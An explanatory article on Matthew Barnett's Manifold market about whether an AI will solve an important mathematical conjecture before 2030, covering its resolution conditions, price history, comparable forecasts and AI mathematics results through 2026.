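# The Manifold market on whether AI will solve an important mathematical conjecture before 2030

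## The question and the conditions for a YES

Manifold's *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?* is a prediction market that Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, opened in 2023. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have some reason to believe but have not proved. The conditions for a YES run to several hundred words. Besides what the AI must do, they cover where the proof appears, how the article describes the AI's part in it, and whether the main idea is short enough to summarise, so an AI could settle a famous conjecture and the market could still end in NO.

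Manifold is a website where anyone can write a question and other users bet on the answer. They bet in mana (Ṁ), a play currency that can't be exchanged for cash, and new users start with Ṁ1,000. A bet buys shares in YES or NO, and each share on the winning side pays Ṁ1 when the market ends. If YES shares cost Ṁ0.75, the site shows a 75% chance, and a trader who spends Ṁ75 gets back Ṁ100 if the answer is YES. A market ends with its resolution, a ruling of YES or NO normally made by the user who wrote the question.

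The market probably opened in 2023, though the exact day is not on record. In April 2025 the oldest comments were marked "2y", and one of those early traders counted seven years to the deadline. Barnett told traders that GPT-4 had written the question, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

GPT-4's first version of the conditions required a solution to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* or *Inventiones Mathematicae*, three of the most selective journals in the field. One trader objected that other journals had similar rankings, and another wondered how likely a solution to one of the listed conjectures was to appear in any of the three. Barnett promised to rewrite that part the same day and did so. His broader journal condition was still in the wording on Manifold in July 2025.

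### The three lists

A conjecture counts as "important" if it appears on any one of three lists. The shortest list, from a private foundation called the Clay Mathematics Institute, contains the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Six were still unsolved when the market opened, because Grigori Perelman had already proved the Poincaré conjecture. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of one of the six, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026.

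Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory* is a much larger and more mixed collection. Guy offered its problems to mathematicians "at all levels of mathematical maturity". The book first came out in 1981, and its third edition, published in 2004, was the latest when Simpson (2016) described it in *CCWA Open Problems Garden*. Barnett's conditions don't specify an edition.

The easiest way onto the combined list is through the Open Problem Garden, a website that mathematicians Matt DeVos and Robert Šámal created in the 2006–07 academic year. Users with an account write the entries. In November 2026 the site's subject counts added up to about 700. P versus NP had the top rating of four stars, while "Strict inequalities for products of filters", a conjecture which its own author had posted, had one. One star marks a problem that "appears of low value, or has not been seriously considered",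 according to the site's *Open problem structure*. Both count as important conjectures for the market, although GPT-4's text justifies the choice of lists on the grounds that mathematicians widely acknowledge their contents as significant.

The Garden also changes over time, and the market has no cut-off date for it. Editors move solved problems to a separate page, and the Garden's *Editorial policy* allows them to move weak submissions to a "second tier". It is unclear whether a second-tier problem is still "on the list". On a literal reading, a conjecture added in 2028 would count if an AI solved it in 2029. Nobody seems to be watching the site closely either. In November 2026 its five most recent items were one graph-theory conjecture and four guides to a mobile game.

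A smaller mismatch is that the market requires a "conjecture" while all three sources collect "problems". For example, one Garden entry is the open problem of which link (a set of knotted loops) has a certain chessboard complex as its complement, with no conjectured answer.

### From a solution to a journal article

The AI must "fully" solve the conjecture, so partial progress does not count. An improved bound, which one trader hoped might be enough, would count only if the listed problem were just to prove that bound.

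The conditions do not specify whether disproving a conjecture counts as solving it. In ordinary mathematical usage it does, since the question is then closed, and the traders who expected an AI to find counterexamples assumed so. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) shows one way to handle this. For P versus NP and the Navier–Stokes problem, an answer in either direction goes through the standard evaluation. For the others, a counterexample can win the prize if it effectively resolves the problem, but earns at most a small award if the problem survives once a special case is excluded. Barnett's market has no such rule for a conjecture that is false for a trivial reason but true after a small change.

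The journal must have a rigorous and transparent peer review process, be indexed by at least one of MathSciNet, Web of Science and Scopus, and have an impact factor of at least 1.0. An impact factor is roughly the number of citations that a journal's average recent article receives in a year. The figure can come from either Clarivate's Journal Citation Reports or Scimago Journal Rank. Scimago's measure is a different quantity that weights citations by the standing of the citing journal, so a journal can reach 1.0 on one measure but not the other.

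The impact factor threshold is less restrictive than the first draft's list of three elite journals, but it could still exclude some good journals. Mathematicians cite few papers and cite them slowly, and respectable specialist journals in number theory and graph theory, the subjects of Guy's book and a large part of the Garden, often have impact factors near or below 1. The Clay Mathematics Institute sets no minimum impact factor. It requires named editors, a published refereeing process and a MathSciNet listing, and it can relax these requirements if experts advise that a solution is probably correct.

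The journal's reviewers must also have judged the proof valid, which publication more or less implies. A proof written in Lean, a computer language in which software can verify every step, would still need their approval.

After publication, six months must pass in which nobody retracts the solution or shows it to be wrong. It is unclear how much of this must happen before the deadline. If the article appears in October 2029, its six months end in April 2030, after the market's last day. On the strictest reading, every condition must hold before 1 January 2030, so the article has to be out by about the end of June 2029. On a looser reading, only publication must come in time, and Barnett waits out the six months before ruling. On the loosest reading, which the grammar of the YES clause just about allows, the AI only has to *solve* the conjecture before 2030, and publication can follow. The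 NO clause supports the strict reading, since it refers to solving a conjecture "according to the above criteria" before the deadline. Long mathematics papers can easily spend a year or more with referees, so the choice of reading could decide the market for any proof from 2028 or 2029.

Finally, the article must explicitly credit an AI system with the solution and describe clearly what the AI did. A line in the acknowledgements about "AI tools" would presumably not be enough. The conditions do not require the AI to be an author.

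### The insight condition

The insight condition requires the AI to have autonomously discovered the primary breakthrough, insight or technique behind the solution. This excludes solutions where a human had the main idea and an AI filled in the details, which the preceding conditions allow. It must also be possible to summarise the discovery accurately within 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols.

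The summary must then pass a thought experiment. Given the summary, a mathematician who worked in the same area a few years earlier, with no AI more advanced than what existed in 2015, would have to be likely to solve the whole conjecture within a year.

The idea behind the test is reasonable. If a competent mathematician could finish the proof from the summary, the AI supplied the missing piece. Otherwise, the proof rests on something that can't be summarised, such as a vast computation. But the test also excludes some successes that most people would find more impressive. For example, a proof might run to several hundred pages and contain a dozen new ideas, none of which is enough alone. Its summary might be too long, or might leave a year's work for a whole team. Harder conjectures seem more likely to need such proofs, so the condition favours the easier conjectures on the lists.

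Its wording is also vague. "Autonomously" could exclude any human steering, or it could allow a team to choose the problem, suggest approaches and discard failed attempts as long as the decisive idea came from the AI. "A few years" and "likely" are not quantified. Nobody can run the experiment, because every mathematician in the area will have heard the answer by the time anyone asks the question.

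The published article is therefore meant to carry the evidence. It should identify the AI's discovery, explain why it was pivotal, and show that humans had found the step hard, for instance by citing earlier failures. GPT-4's text breaks "pivotal" down further:

- **Necessity:** without the discovery, the conjecture would remain unsolved or the proof would be invalid.
- **Novelty:** the discovery differs from earlier approaches, and the difference explains why it worked.
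- **Impact:** the discovery led to other essential parts of the proof, or gave a new perspective that made the solution possible.

No author could show that a conjecture would have stayed unsolved forever without one particular idea. The alternative under the necessity condition is easy to meet, because almost any proof is invalid without its key step. The larger obstacle is that mathematicians usually just state and prove theorems in their papers, and many say little about how they found the argument. One trader gave an AI at least a 90% chance of solving an important conjecture on its own, but thought the requirements on the article's description might lower the chance of a YES to about 40%.

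If an AI plainly had the idea but the article never discusses necessity or impact, Barnett has room to treat such an account as evidence rather than a requirement. The criteria say that the AI "must" have made the discovery, but only that the article "should" contain the account. The decision would initially be Barnett's. If a question's author does not act, a Manifold guide for moderators says that they try to reach the author, for a couple of months if need be. If that fails, three moderators can resolve the market if they agree unanimously on how to read it. Otherwise it resolves N/A, which cancels the market and returns the traders' mana. Moderators do not overturn an author's ruling if it is defensible, "even if poorly". Barnett could also settle many of these doubts in advance, and Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* tells authors to clarify criteria that are too vague or that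 events have made unworkable.

### The traders' hard cases

The traders' liveliest argument was about whether a brute-force search should count. Bolton Bailey, who leaned towards YES, expected somebody to solve one of the listed problems by searching through possible counterexamples, with machine learning improving the search. Another trader doubted that this should count, because it looked too much like existing computer-aided mathematics. A third replied by quoting the insight condition, and thought that some brute-force solutions would fail it.

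The discussion then turned to Marijn Heule, a computer scientist known for settling mathematical problems with SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and searches for values that make the whole formula true. If there are none, it can produce a proof of that. In 2016 Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to show that any way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue leaves some Pythagorean triple (three whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$) all in one colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. One trader complained that such work produces enormous proofs without yielding any insight.

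The complaint is fair, but the size of the proof may not rule this case out. SAT solvers existed in 2015, so the mathematician in the thought experiment may use one. Given a few pages on how to encode the problem and split up the search, and enough computing time, that mathematician might well finish within a year. The case is weak on autonomy, because Heule and colleagues worked out the encoding and the splitting, and the solver only ran the search they had set up.

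A reply in the thread tried the opposite extreme: a "legendary paper" whose insight, "such as it is", takes far fewer than 5,000 words, on a problem that had been open for hundreds of years before a computer cracked it. This is almost certainly Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, a paper of two sentences. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler had conjectured that at least $n$ positive $n$th powers are needed to add up to another $n$th power, for every $n$ above 2. Lander and Parkin searched directly on a CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the time, and found four fifth powers that do it:

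$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

If an AI had found this, the result would clearly pass the thought experiment, because its summary is a single line that a mathematician of 1960 could have checked with pencil and paper. It is much less clear whether a lucky row of numbers is a "breakthrough, insight, or technique". The trader conceded that it was not particularly insightful, but argued that two centuries of failure were evidence of its necessity, novelty and impact. Even if one accepts that argument, the article would be a problem, because its two sentences leave no space to explain why the discovery was pivotal.

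Something very similar could still happen. The Open Problem Garden's page on Euler lists the next case, which asks for five sixth powers that add up to a sixth power, or a proof that none exist, so for this entry at least, a counterexample counts as an answer. The research group Epoch AI includes the open cases in a set of unsolved problems for AI. Its *Euler's Sum of Powers Conjecture* warns that a brute-force hit for one exponent "may not be very interesting or insightful". The group would prefer a construction that works for every exponent above 5, or an efficient way of generating counterexamples. Either would fit Barnett's insight condition far better than a list of integers.

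The same reply offered the Aouchiche–Hansen conjecture as a better example, because the insight there is "a little bit more human". It comes from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. The distance between two vertices is the number of edges on the shortest route between them, and the diameter $D$ is the largest distance in the graph. The proximity $\pi$ is the average distance from the best-placed vertex to all the others. One can also write all the distances into a square table and compute its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise the table, in order from the largest, $\partial_1$, down. Mustapha Aouchiche and Pierre Hansen conjectured that for every connected graph with at least four vertices

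$$\pi + \partial_{\lfloor 2D/3 \rfloor} > 0$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, Wagner (2021) used a neural network to search for a counterexample. The network had no information about the problem. It built graphs on 30 vertices by making 435 yes-or-no choices, one for each possible edge, and received a score only when a graph was finished. The program kept the best-scoring graphs, adjusted the network to make similar choices more often, and repeated this for a few days. The best graph reached about 0.4, but a counterexample needs zero or less. By then all the leading graphs had the same shape, a long path with a star near its middle, so Wagner stopped the run and scaled the shape up. The resulting counterexample has 203 vertices: a path of 13, with the other 190 each attached to a vertex next to the path's midpoint.

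The trader's summary was that attaching enough copies of K4 (four vertices, all joined to each other) to a path will eventually break the bound. Wagner's final graph has single vertices instead, but a one-line summary is clearly possible, and a mathematician with ordinary 2015 software could have done the rest in an afternoon. Two other conditions look harder to meet. The discovery was not wholly autonomous, because the network produced a near miss and Wagner recognised what it meant. Novelty is also doubtful, because Wagner points out that Aouchiche and Hansen's own paper already used graphs of this type to show that the sum can fail to be positive if one takes the next eigenvalue down. They apparently never tried a large enough graph of that type.

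A trader asked Barnett whether the market would have resolved YES if one of the problems in a paper, apparently Wagner's, had been on the lists. As of April 2025, no reply appeared below the question. An answer would have been the most useful clarification, because the same issue arises whenever a machine finds the pattern and a human finishes the proof.

### Van Doorn's alternative

Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, later wrote a Manifold market that avoids several of these difficulties by leaving journals out. *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* resolves YES or NO separately for each year up to 2040. It covers the 129 open problems in Wikipedia's list of conjectures as of 1 August 2025, and a comment preserves all the names so that later edits to Wikipedia cannot change the market's list. The list includes the Riemann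 hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture, but not P versus NP, which is on two of Barnett's lists.

The deadline applies to the date on which somebody posts a valid proof. A majority of the mathematical community must come to accept the proof, and van Doorn keeps the market open long enough for disputes to surface. How to establish a majority is left to judgment. The Clay Mathematics Institute also requires general acceptance, but it lists what it may consider (articles, conferences and awards that deal with the solution) and waits at least two years after publication.

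If humans and an AI collaborate, van Doorn requires the AI to have done more than 90% of the work, but does not require it to show insight. Humans may rewrite a finished proof to make it more readable. SAT solvers count as AI, but any human effort to translate the problem for them counts as human work. Van Doorn expects to reject most SAT solver proofs for that reason, and gives the Pythagorean triple problem as an example. Wagner's counterexample would probably have failed for the same reason. In March 2026, van Doorn added two rules. If a conjecture has several versions, the AI must prove the strongest. If a proof depends essentially on human work less than three months old, van Doorn may treat it as a collaboration.

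These rules leave gaps too. They mention only a "valid proof", so it is unclear, as in Barnett's market, whether refuting one of the 129 would count. There is also no way to measure 90% of a proof. But van Doorn has promised not to bet on the market, while Barnett's conditions include no such promise, and the rules on timing are much clearer. If an AI posts a proof in December 2029 and mathematicians accept it in 2031, van Doorn's answer for 2030 is YES, whereas the proof would be too late for Barnett's market on the strict reading.

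## The price from 2023 to 2026

Bettors on Manifold usually trade with an automated market maker rather than another person. This program sells YES and NO shares from a pool and calculates the price from the shares that remain. Even a small bet therefore normally moves the price, and the smaller the pool, the further it moves.

### How a bet moves the price

The formula is simplest for a market that opens at 50%. Let $y$ and $n$ be the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool. The price of YES is then

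$$\frac{n}{n+y}$$

so YES gets dearer as YES shares run out. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, set out what happens when a trader spends $x$ mana on YES. The program turns the money into $x$ YES shares and $x$ NO shares and adds them all to the pool. It then gives the trader $q$ YES shares, just enough to bring the product of the two numbers back to its old value:

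$$(y+x-q)(n+x)=yn$$

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 YES shares and 1,000 NO shares, and a trader bets Ṁ100 on YES. The bet adds 100 shares of each kind. To bring the product of the two share counts back to 1,000,000, the program keeps 909 YES shares and gives the trader the other 191, which cost about Ṁ0.52 each before fees. The price rises from 50% to 1,100 ÷ 2,009, or 54.8%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would raise the price only to 50.5%.

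An author can also open a market at some other probability $p$. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the program then holds the weighted geometric mean $y^p n^{1-p}$ constant. The price becomes $pn/(pn+(1-p)y)$, but bets work the same way. Barnett's opening probability is not on record.

### The recorded prices

The oldest known price is 70.23%, recorded only in a comment by gpt-manifold, a trading bot that ran on GPT-4. The bot estimated that the true chance was somewhat lower. Manifold gives only rough ages for comments, which put this one in 2023 or the first half of 2024. A trader remarked in 2023 that "70+%" seemed like "really high confidence", which suggests the price was similar then.

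Stored copies of the page show three more prices: 80% on 17 January, 76% on 16 April and 71% on 12 July 2025. No price from 2024 or from after July 2025 has been found, nor has any record of a resolution.

By July 2025, 275 people had traded a total of about Ṁ21,000, which is a lot for Manifold. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sampled 6,272 of the site's markets on outside events and found that the median market had 12 traders, not counting its creator, who together bought about Ṁ1,500 of shares. At the early 2024 rate of Ṁ100 to the dollar, Ṁ21,000 was worth only $210.

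Most of the trading had also happened long before. Between January and July 2025 the number of traders rose from 273 to 275, while the total traded stayed at Ṁ21,000 to the nearest thousand, so the price fell nine points on less than Ṁ1,000 of trading. The July copy also shows an unlabelled figure of 2.4k, which is probably the mana that Barnett and others had put into the pool. If the pool was that size and nobody bet the other way, a bet of about Ṁ330 on NO would have moved the price from 80% to 71%. Manifold gives each new user about three times that amount, so the whole fall could reflect one person's opinion.

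### Prices and events

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's top school students. Their score was at the silver-medal level, one point short of gold. Around August a trader bought Ṁ100 of YES and commented that it "has become much more likely the more i think about it", without mentioning the Olympiad.

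Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came next. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced the stronger o3 on 20 December. The price was 80% on 17 January 2025, four weeks after the o3 announcement and three days before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. On 16 April, the day OpenAI released o3 to the public, the price was 76%.

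The next Olympiad took place on 15 and 16 July 2025. Shortly beforehand, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. Within days of the contest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had reached one by solving five of the six problems. The last known price of Barnett's market is from three days before the contest, so it doesn't reflect these results.

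The price might not have risen anyway. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to try them. But it points out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so success on them would not necessarily carry over to research.

AI models began solving open problems in late 2025, many of them Erdős problems, the more than 1,000 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt rated the early solutions at about the level of an easy or medium Olympiad problem. By May 2026, mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in the models' work on some Erdős problems, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Nature*. *An Anthropic mathematician just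 solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. How Barnett's market reacted to any of this is unknown.

The price fell in the first half of 2025 while the models were getting better at mathematics, and it ended up about where it had been in 2023. The dates don't show why. Some traders may have reread the conditions and found them harder than they remembered, although the comment that gave the conditions as a reason for a possible 40% was already on the page in January, when the price was 80%. The January price may also have been a brief spike after o3. Or the traders of 2023 may have expected roughly this much progress, and anyone who gave 70% because of that expectation had no reason to go higher when the progress came on schedule.

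### Similar questions

Other forecasts from the same period moved in different directions. They include van Doorn's market on 129 conjectures, which does not require a journal article, and two questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines users' probabilities and has no trading. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about when an AI will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published in a refereed journal. The older and more popular *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* is about who solves the next problem, whenever that happens.

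| Question | Date | Chance | Participants | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves one of 129 conjectures before 2030 | 29 October 2025 | 47% | 16 | Manifold |
| | 14 December 2025 | 43% | 19 | Manifold |
| | 18 April 2026 | 53% | 24 | Manifold |
| AI settles a Millennium problem, in a journal, before 2030 | early 2025 | 39% | 14 | Metaculus |
| | 11 August 2025 | 27% | 18 | Metaculus |
| | 19 June 2026 | 26.5% | 17 | Metaculus |
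| AI solves the next Millennium problem | December 2024 | 40% | 223 | Metaculus |
| | November 2025 | 38% | not shown | Metaculus |

The forecast on Metaculus's journal question fell by 12 points over a period that included the Olympiad gold medals. There were so few participants that much of the fall could come from a few pessimists among the four more people who had joined by August. The forecast then hardly changed until June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result. It may still turn out to be reasonable, since a proof also has to get through a journal before 2030.

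Traders in Van Doorn's market raised their estimate between December and April, as AI solved more open problems. The "before 2027" answer rose more, from 13% to 29%, but was down to 21% in June.

On 15 April 2025, Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* gave a 47% chance that anyone, human or AI, would have a recognised proof before 2030. The next day, Barnett's market gave a 76% chance that an AI would solve a problem on the three lists. If the two prices were roughly consistent, traders in Barnett's market were relying mostly on the hundreds of easier problems in the Open Problem Garden and Guy's book.

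### Why the price may react slowly

A trader who was sure in July 2025 that the right price was 90%, and bought YES at 71%, would have had an expected gain of 27%. But the market would not pay out until about 2030, so the gain was only around 5% a year, and the same mana could earn more in markets that ended within a month. The trader could sell early if others came to agree, but hardly anyone was trading.

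In December 2025, Van Doorn's market priced a proof before 2032 at 65% and a proof before 2033 at 63%. These prices were inconsistent, because any proof that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. A trader could have bought YES for 2033 and NO for 2032 for a total of Ṁ0.98 and been certain of getting at least Ṁ1 back. But the profit was only 2%, and the wait could last until 2032. In April 2026, the price for 2032 was still two points higher than the price for 2033.

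Experimental evidence also suggests that a stray bet can have a lasting effect on the price. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi took 817 Manifold markets and randomly raised each one's price by five points, lowered it by five points or left it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered more in markets with more traders and more activity. Barnett's market had many traders but little recent activity, so it is hard to say which group it resembles. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would not resolve by the end of 2025 because very long-run markets are less representative of those on other platforms. They accept, however, that such markets, "e.g. resolving in 2030", may be relatively easy to manipulate.

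Manifold's general record is good. By its own figures, its prices are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, so events priced at 70% happen near 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap of 0.9 points for markets on outside events. However, they used final prices, and half of those markets closed within about a month of opening, so their result doesn't show that prices are accurate four years before a market closes.

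*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* also finds that Manifold prices overstate the chance of YES by about eight points early in a market's life, six at the midpoint and one near the end. A simple correction for this would lower Barnett's 71% to around 65%, but that would be a mistake if traders in this field tend to understate the chance of YES, and the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis suggest that some did. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast was still around 2035 just before a proof arrived, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

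*Manifold Markets isn't very good* criticises the site more broadly. It points to the same lean towards YES, and to a forecasting contest in which Manifold did worse than a simple average of the same number of people's predictions. It also reports a Brier score of 0.168 for Manifold and 0.111 for Metaculus. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The post acknowledges that the two sites were not answering all the same questions. A frequent Manifold user replied that the contest came very early, before most of the current top traders had joined or had enough mana to move prices, but admitted that the site had performed badly.

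*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* makes a fairer comparison, using questions that a bot had copied from one site to the other. Metaculus tended to update faster on these, apparently because more of its users revised their forecasts. The copied markets were not always busy, and a busy market should update faster because the first trader to act on news makes the most profit. Rasooly and Rozzi describe Manifold's Brier scores as comparable to Metaculus's but slightly worse.

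Play-money markets can react quickly to news. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result in July 2025, a Manifold market on an AI gold medal jumped to 93%, as a commenter noted under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The news bore directly on that market's question, and traders did not have to guess what a journal would print years later.

Real-money prices aren't always sensible either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large real-money sites, accuracy varies with the topic and the time left before resolution. In the week after the Riemann proof, the real-money price on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low, the jump was an overreaction, and the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 made no sense.

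## Which AI results of 2026 meet the conditions

By December 2026 AI systems had settled conjectures on at least two of Barnett's three lists. The published article has to stand for six months, and the listed conjectures that drew the most attention were settled in July or later, so none of them can have met every condition yet. The unit distance conjecture was settled in May, which would have left just enough time if a journal had published the result immediately, but it is probably on none of the lists.

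### Erdős problems

An Erdős problem counts for the market only if it is in one of the three lists. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős problems on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that many are obscure and that Bloom sometimes had to work out what Erdős meant. Guy's book covers many of Erdős's questions in number theory. A question about graphs would normally have to be in the Open Problem Garden.

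The AI systems Aristotle (Harmonic) and Aletheia (Google DeepMind) had resolved 13 of about 700 Erdős problems by September, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey by Yang-Hui He based on a conference lecture. The most interesting case for the market is problem #1196. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as the primes. The conjecture is that if every member of such a set is very large, the sum of $1/(a \log a)$ over all members $a$ can't be much more than 1.

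Yang-Hui He had heard that the person who obtained a correct proof from an AI was an amateur with school-level mathematics. If so, the case for the AI's autonomy is unusually strong, since the human could hardly have supplied the main idea. It is unclear whether Guy's book includes the problem, and the proof can count toward a YES resolution only if it does.

A result that few people have heard of could easily settle the market. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026 on arXiv, the site where most mathematicians share papers before journals referee them. Authors disclosed using AI in 3,575 of these papers, and in 1,712 of those the AI contributed to the mathematics itself, most often by helping to construct a proof. The share of papers with such a contribution rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August.

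Those 1,712 papers yielded 717 records of work on named open problems. In 510 of the records, the authors described the problem as fully resolved, by proof in 329 cases and by refutation in 181. A language model assigned these labels from the authors' own descriptions, and nobody checked the mathematics. The AI may also have done only a small part of the work in some of the papers. Many of the problems are probably too recent for the 2004 edition of Guy's book, because only 92 of the 329 records that give a year are for problems from before 2000. But combinatorics and number theory had the most records, and those subjects make up much of the Garden and all of Guy's book, so it would be surprising if none of the 510 were on either list.

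In October OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Yang-Hui He says they range from work at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, to claims that are wrong.

### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives more than $n$ such pairs, by a factor that grows extremely slowly. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, the number of pairs is below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements that beat this bound for one fixed $\varepsilon$, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give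 a shorter version of the proof, which they checked themselves. Their explicit example has an $\varepsilon$ of about $6\times10^{-38}$.

The construction starts with a lattice (a regular grid of points) in a space of $f$ complex dimensions. If the lattice contains many vectors whose coordinates all have absolute value 1, then many pairs of lattice points in a large box differ by one of these vectors, because adding such a vector to every point in the box leaves most of them inside it. The construction then keeps just one coordinate of every point. Each point becomes a single complex number, which is a point on the plane, and the two points in each pair are exactly one unit apart.

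The construction disproves the conjecture only if the number of these special vectors grows exponentially with $f$ while the lattice stays reasonably compact. The model took its lattices from number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. Erdős's grid corresponds to a single small field. The model's new step was to use an infinite sequence of ever larger fields. Mathematicians already knew how to build such a sequence using a 1960s theorem of Golod and Shafarevich.

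This result fits the insight condition better than any other from 2026. The idea can be explained in a few paragraphs, and the human version gives a complete proof from known tools in about four pages. A number theorist who had that summary in 2020 would very likely have finished the proof within a year. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. In its recorded reasoning, the model turned to the key objects with the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." Alon and colleagues say that others had thought of trying number fields before, but that most experts probably believed the conjecture was true. They also explicitly credit the model with the result.

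The conjecture must also be on one of the lists. It isn't a Clay problem, and because it is a geometry question, it would fit better in *Unsolved Problems in Geometry*, which Guy wrote with Hallard Croft and Kenneth Falconer, than in Guy's number theory book. Barnett didn't include the geometry book. The number theory book contains a few problems about points on grids, though, so we can't rule out that the conjecture is there based on the title alone.

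### Two conjectures from the Open Problem Garden

The cycle double cover conjecture is on the Garden's list. In a graph, a cycle is a closed route that visits no vertex twice, and a bridge is an edge that lies on no cycle. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles such that every edge lies on exactly two of them. For a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection. The conjecture is difficult for graphs that can't be drawn on a flat surface without crossings, because they have no such obvious faces.

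OpenAI's system proved the conjecture in July, and a Lean version exists. Graph theorists had been trying to prove it since the 1970s, so an article could easily show that humans found the problem hard. The proof is less certain to meet the insight condition. Lean can confirm that every step is valid, but not whether the proof depends on one compact idea or many separate ones.

The second result, also from July, is about polynomial maps. Such a map takes $n$ numbers and returns $n$ polynomials in them. For example,

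$$(x,y)\mapsto(x+y^2,\;y)$$

has the inverse $(x,y)\mapsto(x-y^2,\,y)$, which is also polynomial. The Jacobian determinant, which one computes from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. In the example it equals 1 everywhere. Any map with a polynomial inverse must have a determinant that is a nonzero constant. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse: if the determinant is a nonzero constant, a polynomial inverse exists.

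Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Claude Fable 5 produced an explicit counterexample in dimension three. Anyone can check it by expanding the determinant to confirm that all the variables cancel, then finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which rules out an inverse. The example extends to every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged.

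For the thought experiment, the summary would be the three polynomials and the two points. A mathematician with ordinary 2015 algebra software could do both steps in minutes, well within the one-year limit. As with Lander and Parkin's fifth powers, one can object that a formula is an answer and not a "breakthrough, insight, or technique". That objection seems weaker here, because a polynomial map whose determinant cancels completely presumably has some structure behind it, whereas a search through whole numbers can find a solution by chance. An article explaining how Claude reached the map would help a lot in answering the objection.

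It is harder to say whether Claude acted autonomously. Yang-Hui He lists Claude Fable as the only system responsible and calls this result and the other main results of the summer "automatic". Jin and colleagues cite Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 as the paper's joint authors. Nearly all of these results began with a serious mathematician who knew what to ask, so if choosing and framing the problem counts as human steering, hardly any result from 2026 would qualify as autonomous.

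The conjecture remains open in dimension two, which Yang-Hui He describes as the hard case that mathematicians now care about. The usual form of the conjecture covers every dimension, so a counterexample in dimension three refutes it, and on a plain reading the AI has "fully" solved it. A trader could argue that the most important part of the problem is still unsolved. Barnett's rules don't address that situation, although the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules do.

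Two results from August would count only if the Garden lists them, and it's unclear whether it does. An internal OpenAI model found the first group that isn't "sofic", meaning roughly that finite permutations can't approximate it. An internal Claude model showed that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, settling a question that goes back to the topologist Heinz Hopf. The sphere paper is about 120 pages long, so a summary might leave a lot for the imaginary mathematician to do.

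### The Clay problems

The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are certainly on the list. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. The prize problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for September's solution. Williams named OpenAI, while Yang-Hui He lists both an internal Claude model and OpenAI's Astra. In his survey, he marks the result "to be confirmed" but adds that the proof has since been formalized in Lean and that only a committee's review remains, which he expects to take more than a year. The market's outcome doesn't depend on which company's system was first, since both are AI.

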